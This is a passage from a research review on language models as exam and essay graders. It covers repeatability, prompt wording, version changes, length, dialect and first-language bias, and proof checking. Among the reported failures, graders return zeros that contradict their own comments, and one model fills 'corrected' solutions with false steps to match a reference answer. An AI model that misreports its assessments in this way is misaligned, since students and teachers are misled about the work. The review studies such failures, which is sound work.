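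Claude Code is a programming tool from Anthropic that can open files, run commands and hand parts of a job to copies of itself. AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, used it to mark a computer graphics exam at King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia. Sixty students had agreed to machine grading and wrote their answers by hand in a mix of Arabic and English. After a single instruction, Claude Code marked one paper and then divided the other 59 among ten copies of Claude Opus 4.6.

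A week later, AlGhamdi had the same model mark 15 of the papers again in a new session, using the same files. The ICC between the two markings was 0.96. Total marks out of 20 differed by 0.78 on average and by 2 at most, and no paper crossed a grade boundary. Marks were less stable on a question that asked for drawings, where the ICC was 0.52 and only 5 of the 15 papers got the same mark both times. With so few papers, the true ICC for that question could be almost anywhere between 0 and 0.8.

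The totals from both runs were too high, averaging about 1.2 and 1.4 marks above AlGhamdi's. The first run's average error was 1.45 marks, nearly twice the average difference between runs, so comparing the two runs would have given little indication of how far the first was from the human marks.

AlGhamdi's main comparison with human marking found a lower average error, 0.85 marks on 20 other papers. But AlGhamdi calculated that figure after comparing the two sets of marks and revising 18 marks for individual questions, including eight human marks raised to match the machine's. The 15 papers marked twice had no such revisions, so 1.45 is the more trustworthy figure, though both figures depend on one human marker.

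A grader can also be almost perfectly repeatable and still be poor at telling good answers from bad ones. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models score 300 short answers three times each. LLaMA-3-8B repeated its score exactly on 97 per cent of the answers and Qwen2.5-7B on 92 per cent. Their scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average of nine human raters, although the raters agreed closely with one another. Both models are old and weak, but the much stronger models in the three-university study also barely changed their marks on repetition, while heavily compressing the range of marks.

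### Changing the model

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared how much scores varied between runs and between models. Twelve models each scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times at a temperature of 0.7. Differences between runs accounted for 8 per cent of the variation in scores. Differences in overall severity between models accounted for 17 per cent, and disagreements between models about particular essays accounted for another 14 per cent.

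On the exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3's grades averaged 30 points above the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged 189 points below. Their correlations with the human marks were almost the same, at 0.50 and 0.53, so a school that compared them only by correlation would have missed the 219-point difference.

Newer versions of the same product also marked differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the essays 133 points less than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite gave them 125 points more than Nova Lite. All five version changes Sunkavalli tested shifted the average by more than chance could explain, though one shift was only 19 points. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups, the second group would appear to write much worse than the first. The school might also have to switch, since providers can withdraw older versions. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude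 Sonnet 4 this way partway through the study, before it could mark any of the English essays.

Sunkavalli also tried a reworded rubric. In Portuguese, the order of the models from harshest to most lenient hardly changed, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.89. In English, the correlation was only 0.56, so which model was harsher depended partly on the rubric's wording.

### Two exams at KAUST

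The most detailed evidence on wording comes from Habibullah and colleagues, mainly at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia. They used two exams, the first a practical test in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. In that exam, 570 students wrote code for questions worth 35 points in total, and two people marked each submission independently. The second exam, in machine learning, was worth about 65 points and had 1,038 students, again with two markers for each submission.

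The researchers tried 171 configurations (combinations of model, prompt and settings) on the first exam and 162 on the second. The usual prompt began with a description of the model as "a strict but fair teaching assistant". It also contained the question, a model solution, the rubric with its part marks, and the student's code. The models could not run the code or see its output.

On the computer vision exam, the two human marks for a submission differed by 2.61 points on average. Habibullah's team call this the human floor. The best configuration, Gemini 3 Flash with the usual prompt, differed from the average of the two human marks by a mean of 1.64 points.

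As in Uto's essay data, comparing a machine with the average of two human marks makes the machine look more accurate than it is. If errors are independent and normally distributed, a machine as error-prone as one human marker would have an expected MAE of √(1.5/2) times the human floor, or about 2.26. Gemini 3 Flash is well below that too. GPT-5.5's MAE of 2.43 is below the human floor but above 2.26.

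To make a fairer comparison, the researchers treated the machine as a third marker. For each student i, with human marks G₁ and G₂ and machine mark M, they calculated

dᵢ = ½(|Mᵢ − G₁ᵢ| + |Mᵢ − G₂ᵢ|) − |G₁ᵢ − G₂ᵢ|

and averaged the result over all students. If the humans give 20 and 26 and the machine gives 22, the machine is 3 points from a human on average and the humans are 6 points from each other, so d is −3. If the machine gives 30, d is +1. A negative average means that the machine disagrees with the humans less than they disagree with each other.

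Gemini 3 Flash averaged −0.54 (95 per cent interval −0.71 to −0.36), which is better than a typical human marker by this measure. GPT-5.5 averaged +0.19, which was statistically indistinguishable from a human, and Claude Opus 5 was worse at +1.13. The test measures how well a machine would fit in with the existing markers, not which marker is right, so a machine that made the same mistakes as the humans would do well on it.

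### The "strict grader" preamble

Habibullah and colleagues then replaced the opening sentence with three harsher ones. The first was "You are a HARSH teaching assistant." The second told the model to award the "MINIMUM defensible score" for any task that was incomplete or faulty, or that departed from the rubric. The third was "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." An instructor worried about generous marking could easily write something similar.

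On the computer vision exam, this raised the MAE of 14 of the 17 open-weight models to 8 or more, which the researchers counted as a collapse. Two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, gave almost every student a zero, and a third, GLM-4-9B, came close. The table shows the MAE for some of the models.

| Model | Vision exam, usual prompt | Vision exam, strict preamble | Machine-learning exam, usual prompt | Machine-learning exam, strict preamble |
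|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.86 | 2.75 | 3.40 | 3.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.43 | 4.43 | 3.54 | 3.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.54 | 5.17 | 4.37 | not tested |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 3.14 | 3.78 | 10.10 | 6.04 |
| GLM-4-32B | 2.85 | 9.66 | 8.03 | 12.18 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 4.50 | 14.91 | 11.12 | 5.58 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.66 | 26.03 | 8.96 | 17.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.31 | 26.04 | 13.16 | 29.58 |
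| *Gap between two humans* | *2.61* | | *5.13* | |

No closed model (one available only through its developer's service) collapsed under the strict preamble on either exam, but keeping the MAE below 8 is a weak standard. GPT-5.5's MAE on the vision exam rose from below the human floor to well above it, and its average mark fell by 2.6 points out of 35. The cheapest Gemini model, Flash-Lite, did collapse on the machine-learning exam when a preamble asked for leniency, with its MAE rising from 7.53 to 17.86.

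Model size had no clear relationship with the damage across the 17 open-weight models. The two largest stayed below the threshold on the vision exam, but both come from the Qwen family, so size may not be the reason.

### Which words did the damage

The researchers first changed only the adjective, calling the teaching assistant strict, rigorous or fair and keeping the second and third sentences. Across five models, the choice of adjective changed the MAE by 0.9 to 2.2 points, in no consistent direction. Mistral-Small-24B still had an MAE of 25 when the prompt called the assistant "fair" but kept the two harsh sentences. When the researchers instead added only the word "harsh" to the usual prompt, the model's MAE was 4.23, close to its normal 3.66.

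They then kept the "HARSH" opening and added the other two sentences separately and together, with these results for MAE on the vision exam:

| Model | Usual prompt | "HARSH" opening only | Plus minimum score | Plus no partial credit | Plus both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.49 | 9.37 | 15.55 | 12.92 | 20.26 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.66 | 5.62 | 10.33 | 26.04 | 26.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.31 | 8.46 | 23.45 | 26.04 | 26.04 |

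The opening sentence did little harm, but either of the other two did a lot. On its own, the ban on partial credit made two of the three models stop grading. None of the models could follow it properly, since they had no way to check whether the code ran.

### How the graders failed

Models with similar MAEs could mark very differently. To tell the patterns apart, Habibullah's team took the students who got zero on the first question and counted how many of them got marks on the second. Five of the open-weight models showed blanket zeroing, in which nearly all of these students got zero on the second question too. Seven marked everyone down but gave few zeros. Gemma-3-27B, for example, had an MAE of 11.55 but gave no student zero on the first question.

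The other five models gave students zero on one question and marks on the next. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave 437 of the 570 students zero on the first question, but gave marks to 284 of those students on the second. Its written comments sometimes contradicted the score. For one student, whom both human graders had given 12 out of 12, the model's comments listed part marks adding up to 10, but it returned a score of zero. The researchers read the comments from two of these models and found such contradictions in 20 per cent of one model's zero scores and 43 per cent of the other's.

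When the researchers removed the list of part marks from the rubric, the mean absolute error rose in all five models they tested, by up to 6.4 points. It should have fallen if the ban on partial credit does damage by conflicting with that list. The researchers suggest that the list may have kept the scores higher, but they leave the cause open, partly because the rest of the rubric was still in the prompt.

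### Why some models improved on the second exam

On the machine-learning exam, the strict preamble made ten open-weight models worse and seven better. Fifteen of the 17 had been marking this exam too generously, so the preamble cancelled some of the error. Qwen3-Coder-30B went from 10.4 points too high on average to 1.6 too low, and its MAE halved. The preamble generally helped models more if they were more generous under the usual prompt (r = −0.73, leaving out the one model that stopped grading). On the vision exam, where few models had been too generous, the preamble helped none of them.

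The MAE can also stay almost the same when marks shift a lot. On the second exam, GPT-5.5's MAE was 3.54 under the usual prompt and 3.70 under the strict preamble, but its marks went from 1.2 points too high on average to 1.4 too low. A student would have scored 2.6 points lower on average under the strict preamble.

### Training the sensitivity away

Habibullah and colleagues first tried to fix four of the damaged graders through prompting. Marking each line of the rubric in a separate request fixed only one of them. Errors returned to roughly their normal level when the model marked the work under both prompts and then settled the differences under the usual one. However, this took three requests per question, and deleting the preamble would have worked almost as well.

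Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. They trained adapters for five open-weight models on about 3,900 marked answers from the two exams, with the average of the two human marks as the target. They tested the fine-tuned models on work from 114 and 208 students that they had kept out of the training.

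The tuned models had MAEs of 1.75 to 2.01 on the vision exam and 3.29 to 3.53 on the machine-learning exam. By the third-marker test, they did better than a human in nine of the ten combinations of model and exam, and about as well in the tenth. The strict preamble hardly changed their MAEs. On the vision exam, it raised the original Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's MAE from 4.06 to 23.81, while the tuned version's went from 1.89 to 1.85. Across all five tuned models, the largest increase under any of three harsh preambles was 0.32 points. Lenient wording still had some effect, raising one model's MAE on the machine-learning exam from 3.45 to 5.26.

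These results depend on having marked answers to the same questions. An adapter trained only on the vision exam cut the average MAE on the machine-learning exam from 7.95 to 5.36, and one trained only on the machine-learning exam cut it on the vision exam from 5.54 to 3.57. Both errors were still larger than the gap between two human graders on the same students (5.19 and 2.83). An instructor with a new exam would probably need people to mark part of it first.

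### What an instructor can infer from one prompt

A good result under one prompt shows that a particular version of a model can mark a particular exam with those instructions, but it is weak evidence about other versions, exams or instructions. GLM-4-32B had the lowest error of the 17 open-weight models on the vision exam under the usual prompt, but the strict preamble more than tripled its error. Under the usual prompt, a model's error on one exam also didn't predict its error on the other (the rank correlation across the 17 models was −0.07).

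An instructor should therefore test a grader on scripts already marked by people, taken from the exam itself, using several prompts, including some written by the staff who will use the grader. The average signed error matters as much as the MAE, because it shows whether a change of wording would raise or lower everyone's marks. The instructor should also avoid telling the grader to withhold partial credit, as Habibullah and colleagues advise.

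The same scripts can be reused whenever the provider changes the model. In Sunkavalli's data, having the old and new versions mark the same 20 essays would have detected four of the five version changes at least 86 per cent of the time. Detecting the smallest change, of 19 points out of 1,000, would have taken about 100 essays.

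## Do machine graders reward style over substance, and are they fair to all writers?

A grader can give repeatable marks that agree well with human ones but are based on different evidence, because students who understand a topic usually also write about it more fluently. Suppose that substance and style correlate at 0.6 across a large class. A human marker gives substance 80 per cent of the weight and style 20 per cent, and a machine does the opposite. Their marks will still correlate at 0.83, which is higher than the correlation between many pairs of human examiners.

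Human and machine graders disagree mainly about writers whose style and substance differ in quality. If both sets of marks average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, a student who is one standard deviation above average in substance and one below in style gets 66 from the human and 54 from the machine. The marks are reversed for a student who is one standard deviation above average in style and one below in substance.

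Real graders seem to weigh evidence differently. At the three UK universities, Corsi and colleagues found that sentence complexity predicted machine marks but not human ones. Models also differ from one another. In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) had six models mark essays and explain the marks. They counted how often the comments praised or faulted each quality, then trained a separate program to predict the marks from those counts. On one set of school essays, praise for ideas was by far the best predictor of GPT-4.1's marks. For GPT-5 mini, criticism of style mattered about as much as praise for ideas. These results show that the comments fit the marks, but a model could reach a mark in some other way and still write comments that fit it.

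A grader asked for separate marks for content and language may still let a general impression of the essay influence both, which researchers call the halo effect. Sunkavalli first found the effect to be at least as strong in language models as in trained human markers, but found no credible difference in a second comparison that used the same marking scheme for both. Having the model mark each quality in a separate request halved the effect.

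### Order, length and authorship

Much of the research on language models as judges is about factors that should not affect a verdict, such as the order of the answers, their length and who wrote them. A good test changes one of these factors and holds the quality of the answers constant.

To test whether order affects a model's choice, researchers show it the same two answers twice, swapping them the second time. A model with no preference for either position will pick the first answer in half of the comparisons. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran this test on 21 models with answers from MT-Bench. The share of first-answer picks differed from one half by 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B, which favoured one position in about 69 per cent of comparisons.

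Repeating the test in the same order would not have revealed the order bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the strongest bias, both had a test–retest reliability above 0.95. The bias matters most to schools that rank essays by comparing them in pairs. It doesn't arise when a model marks each essay in a separate request.

Norman and colleagues measured length bias by correlating the difference in length between two answers with the model's verdict. All 21 correlations were below 0.011. These results suggest little length bias, but they don't isolate the effect of length, because a longer answer may also be better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used a cleaner test, with pairs in which one answer had extra filler and pairs in which one answer had lost some of its content. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o penalised filler but still preferred complete answers to shortened ones, while two Gemini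 models and a Llama model tended to prefer the longer answer in both cases. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested models that judge images as well as text, and found that making an answer wordier without changing its meaning affected their judgments more than changing the order did.

Style can have little effect on a machine grader's marks, at least when it marks answers for their content. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested one scoring system based on a language model by adding text that restated the question or named the skill under test. The additions did not raise the marks. Duplicating parts of an answer generally lowered them, although it had raised marks in studies of older scoring software. Simpler words and sentences made little difference. Spelling errors had no noticeable effect until more than 30 per cent of the characters were wrong, whereas earlier studies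 had found that they made a large difference to human raters' marks.

Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own answers. *MM-JudgeBias* found that models tended to give their own answers higher scores, but a model should do that if its answers are better. Researchers can control for quality by comparing equally good answers from different authors, or by keeping the text the same and changing the author's name. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment that used the second method, in which three commercial models judged AI-written blog posts with true, false or no author names. The name "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, so Claude seemed to favour itself and Gemini seemed to mark itself down. The models may have been responding to each name's reputation, in which case the result is weak evidence about self-preference.

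The same difficulty arises when a machine marks essays by students and by AI. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), GPT-4.1 wrote 20 essays for the Estonian school-leaving exam. A GPT-based grader gave 19 of them the maximum of 27 points and the other one 26. It gave students' essays an average of 18.2 points, while human examiners gave them 13.95. The grader may have scored the AI essays nearly 9 points higher than the students' because it favours AI writing or because the AI essays were better. Finding out would require human examiners to mark both kinds without knowing who wrote them. If the grader favours AI writing, its marks will exceed the human ones by more on the AI essays than on the students'.

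### Short essays gain and long essays lose

Mathew and colleagues had six language models grade 3,352 essays by American school students from the public ASAP collection and 1,917 essays by university students learning English from the DREsS collection. Three of the models, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3, date from before 2025. The others were GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Scout. The models agreed poorly with human raters on both collections. On the ASAP essays, two human raters had a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK, a measure of agreement) of 0.72 with each other, and no model exceeded 0.30 with either of them. The highest QWK on the DREsS essays was 0.34.

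The researchers then read the essays on which the models and humans differed most. Compared with humans, the models tended to give higher marks to short, undeveloped essays that at least addressed the question, and lower marks to longer, well-developed essays with small mistakes, which the models' comments often mentioned. A grammar checker found errors, mostly in spelling, in every essay with the top human mark, so the human raters had evidently tolerated them. Mathew and colleagues acknowledge that the available data cannot show whether the raters were tolerant because the content was good.

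Compression could produce part of this pattern, because short essays mostly get low marks from humans and long ones high marks. But a grader that only squeezed the human marks towards the middle would leave their order unchanged, so its marks would have the same rank correlation with length as theirs. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 18 open-weight models mark 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0, a newer collection of American school essays with a six-point scale. Human marks correlated with length at 0.73, and the models' marks at between 0.24 and 0.51. The typical model marked the shortest fifth of essays 0.52 points too high and the longest fifth 0.78 points too low.

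Longer essays still got higher marks from these models, just as longer assignments did at the three UK universities. They lost only in comparison with human marks, which rose more steeply with length. On other kinds of essay, the machine's marks can rise more steeply. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, compared the two correlations for Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024:

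| Collection | Writers | Correlation of human marks with length | Correlation of machine marks with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | American school students | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS | Learners of English | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE | Learners of English | 0.18 | 0.33 |

The correlation between length and score varied much less for the machine than for the human raters, so whether the machine seems to undervalue or overvalue length depends largely on how much the human raters rewarded length. These correlations are consistent with the padding tests, because students who write more usually also say more.

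The human raters of ASAP 2.0 may have been wrong to reward length so strongly. Rangel and Davalos turned word counts into marks with a formula fitted to 100 human-marked essays. Its QWK with the human marks on the remaining essays was 0.69, while the best of the 18 models reached 0.60. (Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.75, but on only 50 essays.) The models also agreed best with humans on the essay questions where human marks depended least on length. Rangel and Davalos suggest that models that give length less weight may follow the rubric more closely. If so, some of their disagreement with human raters is a sign of better marking.

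### Raw gaps and matched gaps

A raw gap is the difference between two groups' average machine marks. It does not show bias by itself, because one group may have written better essays. A matched gap is the same difference measured only between essays that human markers judged equally good.

Average error can hide a matched gap completely. Suppose two groups of students each write three essays that deserve 50, 60 and 70:

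| | Marks deserved | Machine marks | MAE | Signed bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50, 60, 70 | 54, 64, 74 | 4 | +4 |
| Group B | 50, 60, 70 | 46, 56, 66 | 4 | −4 |
| Both | | | 4 | 0 |

The machine gives a student in group A 8 points more than an equally good student in group B, even though it is equally accurate for both groups, has no overall bias, and gives marks that correlate with the deserved marks at 0.90. For an essay that deserves 60, those 8 points separate an upper from a lower second-class mark.

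Matching essays on human marks has two weaknesses. If human markers share the machine's bias, the comparison won't detect it. Noise in the human marks can also create a gap between groups when the machine is unbiased. Suppose human marks have reliability ρ in both groups and one group's average true score is D points higher. Among essays with the same human mark, a perfect grader will give that group (1 − ρ) × D points more on average, because the human mark is more likely to understate the true score of an essay from the stronger group. With a reliability of 0.7 and groups 10 points apart, the gap is 3 points.

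### Second-language writers

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) is the largest comparison of machine marks by first language. It covers 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, with 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 languages. At least two trained raters had scored each essay, but the public data include only a low, medium or high band. Gayed scored all the essays from 0 to 5 with a version of Gemma 3 fine-tuned on 480 other essays.

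Human raters had put 61 per cent of German speakers' essays in the high band and 17 per cent of Japanese speakers', so a similar raw gap in the machine's scores would not show that it scored Japanese speakers more harshly than the raters did. But the machine's scores also differed between groups within each band. Among medium-band essays, speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish scored 0.33 points higher on average than speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The gap was 0.30 points among high-band essays and 0.21 among low-band ones.

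This barely showed in overall accuracy. The machine's band matched the human one for 76.5 per cent of German speakers' essays and 79.1 per cent of Japanese speakers'. In the high band, however, the machine marked down 14 per cent of the German speakers' essays and 48 per cent of the Japanese speakers'. In the medium band, it was much less accurate for German speakers, whose essays it tended to score too high.

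The mix of languages in the training essays does not explain the gap. Korean speakers wrote 56 of those essays and Spanish speakers wrote 52, but the machine scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it. Gayed leaves two explanations open. The machine may respond to features that are common among speakers of a particular first language but have little to do with quality. Or the essays by speakers of European languages may have been better than others in the same band, since the bands are wide enough for quality to vary within them (the medium band covers scores from 2.5 to 3.5).

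A rough calculation suggests that the second explanation accounts for only part of the gap. If each regional group's human scores followed a bell curve, even a perfect grader would show a gap of about 0.1 points because of the medium band's width. If the human scores also had a reliability of 0.8, noise would raise the gap to nearly 0.2, still well below the 0.33 that Gayed found. Some bias seems likely, but measuring it would require the raters' original scores.

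Learners may also lose marks when a machine judges grammar more strictly than human raters do. On the ELLIPSE essays, Kucia and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B marked grammar 1.04 points below the human raters' scores on a five-point scale, but cohesion only 0.12 below. On DREsS, it marked language 0.50 points below the human scores and content 0.18 above. The researchers did not tell the model that the writers were learners, and they suggest it may have applied a native speaker's standard. They did not compare learners with native speakers of equal ability, so the results are evidence that the model grades grammar severely, but not that it scores learners lower than equally able native speakers.

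Where an exam lets students choose which language to write in, that choice could also affect their scores. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) had eight automatic judges score the same content in several languages, and every judge's average score differed by language. General-purpose models gave their highest scores to text in languages such as Hindi and Hebrew, and some of their lowest to text in Italian, French and Spanish. Because the content was matched, the gaps can't be explained by what the writers had to say, though translation quality might still affect the scores.

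### Dialect, gender and race

African American English has its own consistent grammar, so a sentence that breaks the rules of standard English may be correct in the dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score chatbots' answers during training, on paired texts in African American and mainstream English. The models often scored the mainstream version higher. They were also about 4 per cent less accurate on average at predicting human preferences for the African American English texts, so the problem went beyond copying the human raters' preferences.

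Some of those pairs came from machine translation, which can produce unnatural dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) starts from real examples of the dialect and reports the same preference for standard English in six open-weight models. Neither study involved marking students' work. The results are most worrying for subjects such as mathematics and science, where dialect has no bearing on whether the reasoning is right. An English exam may legitimately require standard English.

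Evidence on gender and race is thinner. Corsi and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which machine scores varied with a writer's gender, race and first language, all of which a model can sometimes infer from the text. The differences were largest when the model inferred correctly. Removing names would not prevent this, so an exam board would need to compare, between groups, how far machine scores fall above or below those of human examiners who marked the same scripts without knowing who wrote them.

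## Can a machine grader tell sound technical reasoning from flawed?

Grading technical work involves at least four tasks: checking the final answer, finding the first wrong step, judging how serious an error is, and accepting a valid method that differs from the model answer. Suppose an exam offers 3 marks for solving x² = 5x, and the model answer factorises the equation to get x = 0 or x = 5. One student divides both sides by x and gets only x = 5. A grader can compare this with the model answer to see that a solution is missing. To find the wrong step, it has to recognise that dividing by x is invalid when x is zero. It must then decide whether to deduct one mark or two. Another student gets both solutions from the quadratic formula and should receive full marks, even though the method differs from the model answer.

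### Checking final answers

Language models check final answers almost perfectly when they have the right answer to compare with. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro check 800 AI-written answers to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The model had to recognise the same answer in different forms, such as "all real numbers except −4" and "(−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞)". It agreed with human graders on 791 of the 800 answers. In the other nine cases, it accepted one wrong answer and rejected eight correct ones (false corrections).

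A right answer can come from bad reasoning, however. One of the Olympiad-style problems asks for every strictly increasing function g that takes all real values and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. OpenAI's o3 tried only functions of the form ax + b, found g(x) = 5x, and gave it as the only solution. The answer is correct, but the argument would earn little or no credit because it never rules out other kinds of function.

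Models give right answers without a valid proof often enough to change how good they look. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) compared grading on the final answer alone with grading that also required a valid proof, using 112 competition problems with definite answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 got similar shares of the answers right. When human judges also checked the proofs, Gemini's score fell by about 8 per cent and o3's by almost 30 per cent.

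### Finding the first wrong step

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, gave six models from 2024 step-by-step solutions that contained a mistake and asked for the first wrong step. The solutions came from two collections, one of school word problems and one of harder mathematics with solutions about twice as long. The models saw the problem and the student's attempt either alone, with a reference solution, or with a corrected version of the attempt. Each model wrote its own corrected version using the reference solution, keeping the student's method and changing as little as possible.

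The table gives the percentage of first errors that four of the models located:

| Model | Word problems: attempt only | With reference | With corrected attempt | Harder problems: attempt only | With reference | With corrected attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 43 | 50 | 61 | 20 | 24 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 50 | 62 | 65 | 24 | 40 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 54 | 64 | 65 | 39 | 44 | 49 |
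| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 45 | 30 | 19 | 22 | 29 | 21 |
| *Random guess* | *18* | | | *10* | | |

Even when given a correct solution, every model missed the first error in more than a third of the word problems. A reference solution may take three steps where the student took six, or omit an unknown the student introduced, so the two are hard to compare line by line. A good correction of the student's own attempt, however, matches the attempt up to the mistake and differs after that.

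Qwen2.5-Math, a model tuned for solving mathematics problems, got worse on the word problems with each kind of help. When it "corrected" an attempt, it often left the first wrong step in place and added false steps later to reach the reference answer. In one such case, it could do the same step correctly when solving the problem alone. Across all the models, whether a model could solve a problem was only weakly related to whether it could find the error in someone else's attempt.

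A model can solve a problem by any route that works, but to grade an attempt, it has to follow the student's route and test each step. Comparing the student's final answer with its own can show that the answer is wrong, but not where the attempt went wrong. If the final answer is right, or the question asks for a proof of a given statement, the comparison doesn't even show whether there is an error.

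Being able to solve a problem still helps a model grade solutions to it. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), which presents an automatic grader called ProofGrader, reports that trouble solving a problem made the grader worse at judging partial progress on it without a reference solution. Models may also overlook the kinds of mistake they make themselves. Dekoninck and colleagues found that o3 correctly judged 77 per cent of its own proofs, compared with 85 to 88 per cent of proofs by three other models. Three of the four models they tested this way judged their own proofs least accurately.

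### Verdicts on whole proofs

The Open Proof Corpus contains 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for 1,010 problems, mostly from secondary-school competitions. Thirteen people who had competed at the IMO, or come close to selection, labelled each proof correct or incorrect. Two of them independently judged about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4 per cent of those. If their mistakes were independent, each was wrong about 5 per cent of the time.

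Dekoninck and colleagues then had language models judge 292 of the proofs. GPT-5 matched the human label on 89.3 per cent, and on 90.8 per cent when it took a majority vote over five runs. By this measure, it was about as accurate as a human judge. GPT-4.1 matched the label on 61.4 per cent, which is below the 64 per cent that a program would have scored by calling every proof wrong, since 36 per cent were correct. Giving the best models an official solution made little difference to their accuracy.

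These results may not carry over to students' proofs, because AI-written proofs fail in different ways. Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect proofs included a statement that the model could not solve the problem. The rest presented a flawed argument as complete. Students more often leave a proof unfinished, skip steps or cross out a false start, and a grader has to interpret all of these.

### How many corrections are false?

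A grader that is right 90 per cent of the time can still flag many right answers as wrong if most of the work is good. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, and the grader flags 90 per cent of wrong answers and 10 per cent of right ones. It flags 18 of the 20 wrong answers and 8 of the 80 right ones, so 8 of the 26 answers it flags, or 31 per cent, are right.

In general, if a share r of the answers is right, and the grader flags a share f of right answers and a share s of wrong ones, then

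share of corrections that are false = rf / (rf + (1 − r)s)

The same grader produces very different results with different classes:

| Right answers per 100 | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Share of corrections that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 57.6 | 3.6 | 6% |
| 80 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| 95 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 68% |

The top row has the same share of correct work as the test proofs in the Open Proof Corpus. A grader could do well on those proofs and still be wrong in most of its corrections to a strong class. In the case with 80 right answers, catching every wrong answer would barely help, since 8 of 28 corrections would still be false. Flagging only 2 per cent of right answers, instead of 10 per cent, would reduce the false corrections to about 1.6 in 19.6, or 8 per cent.

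The grader is much more reliable when it passes an answer. Only 2 of the 74 answers it does not flag are wrong, so a teacher with limited time should recheck the flagged answers first.

An overall accuracy figure does not show how often a grader objects to correct work. A direct test is to give it work that should contain no errors. In one such test, described in *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), a feedback tool running on o4-mini reviewed exemplary solutions from a first-year course. Most of its feedback was sound, and it found real faults, including a calculation error and two solutions that proved the wrong statement. It also objected to some correct steps, but most of these false objections could be avoided by telling the tool which results the solutions were allowed to assume.

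### Students' proofs in a university course

*When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared human and machine grading on real students' proofs. The study sampled 30 submissions for the hardest proof question on an assignment in an American computer science course. The question had five parts, each leading to the next. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate assistant and a system built on OpenAI's o3-mini independently graded each submission by choosing one of several rubric categories for the quality of the solution. In the system, two copies of o3-mini proposed a category and a third picked between them. The system had the rubric, the instructor's solution and the student's answers to earlier parts.

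| Part of the question | Graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed | Graduate assistant and model agreed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 100% |
| B | 100% | 73% |
| C | 73% | 63% |
| D | 70% | 67% |
| E | 93% | 33% |
| All parts | 87% | 67% |

Most of the overall gap comes from parts B and E. On C and D, the graduate assistants disagreed with the undergraduate assistants nearly as often as with the model. The undergraduate assistants and the model were further apart on D, agreeing on only 47 per cent of submissions. The gap on part E is too large to be due to chance, even with 30 submissions. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that later parts are harder to grade because the grader has to decide how far to forgive an error carried over from an earlier part.

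When the two human assistants disagreed, one had often missed an error. When the model disagreed with them, it had often found a real error but treated it as more serious than they did. The model also gave lower grades to students who skipped steps the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes to students whose approach differed a lot from the instructor's solution.

These penalties were false corrections when the skipped steps were acceptable or the unfamiliar approach was valid. The model made them unprompted, since no student had argued with it. Mahinpei and colleagues did not count them, so we cannot tell from the study what share of the disagreements they caused. The model may have had no information about which steps the course allowed students to skip, because such conventions are often unwritten.

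The model's comments were more useful than its grades. Thirteen other assistants ranked anonymous feedback on the same submissions. Where both human graders had written comments, the assistants ranked the model's feedback first in 28 of 81 cases, slightly more often than the graduate assistants' feedback. For work that was already correct, they complained that the model's feedback was too long and included requests for unnecessary explanations.

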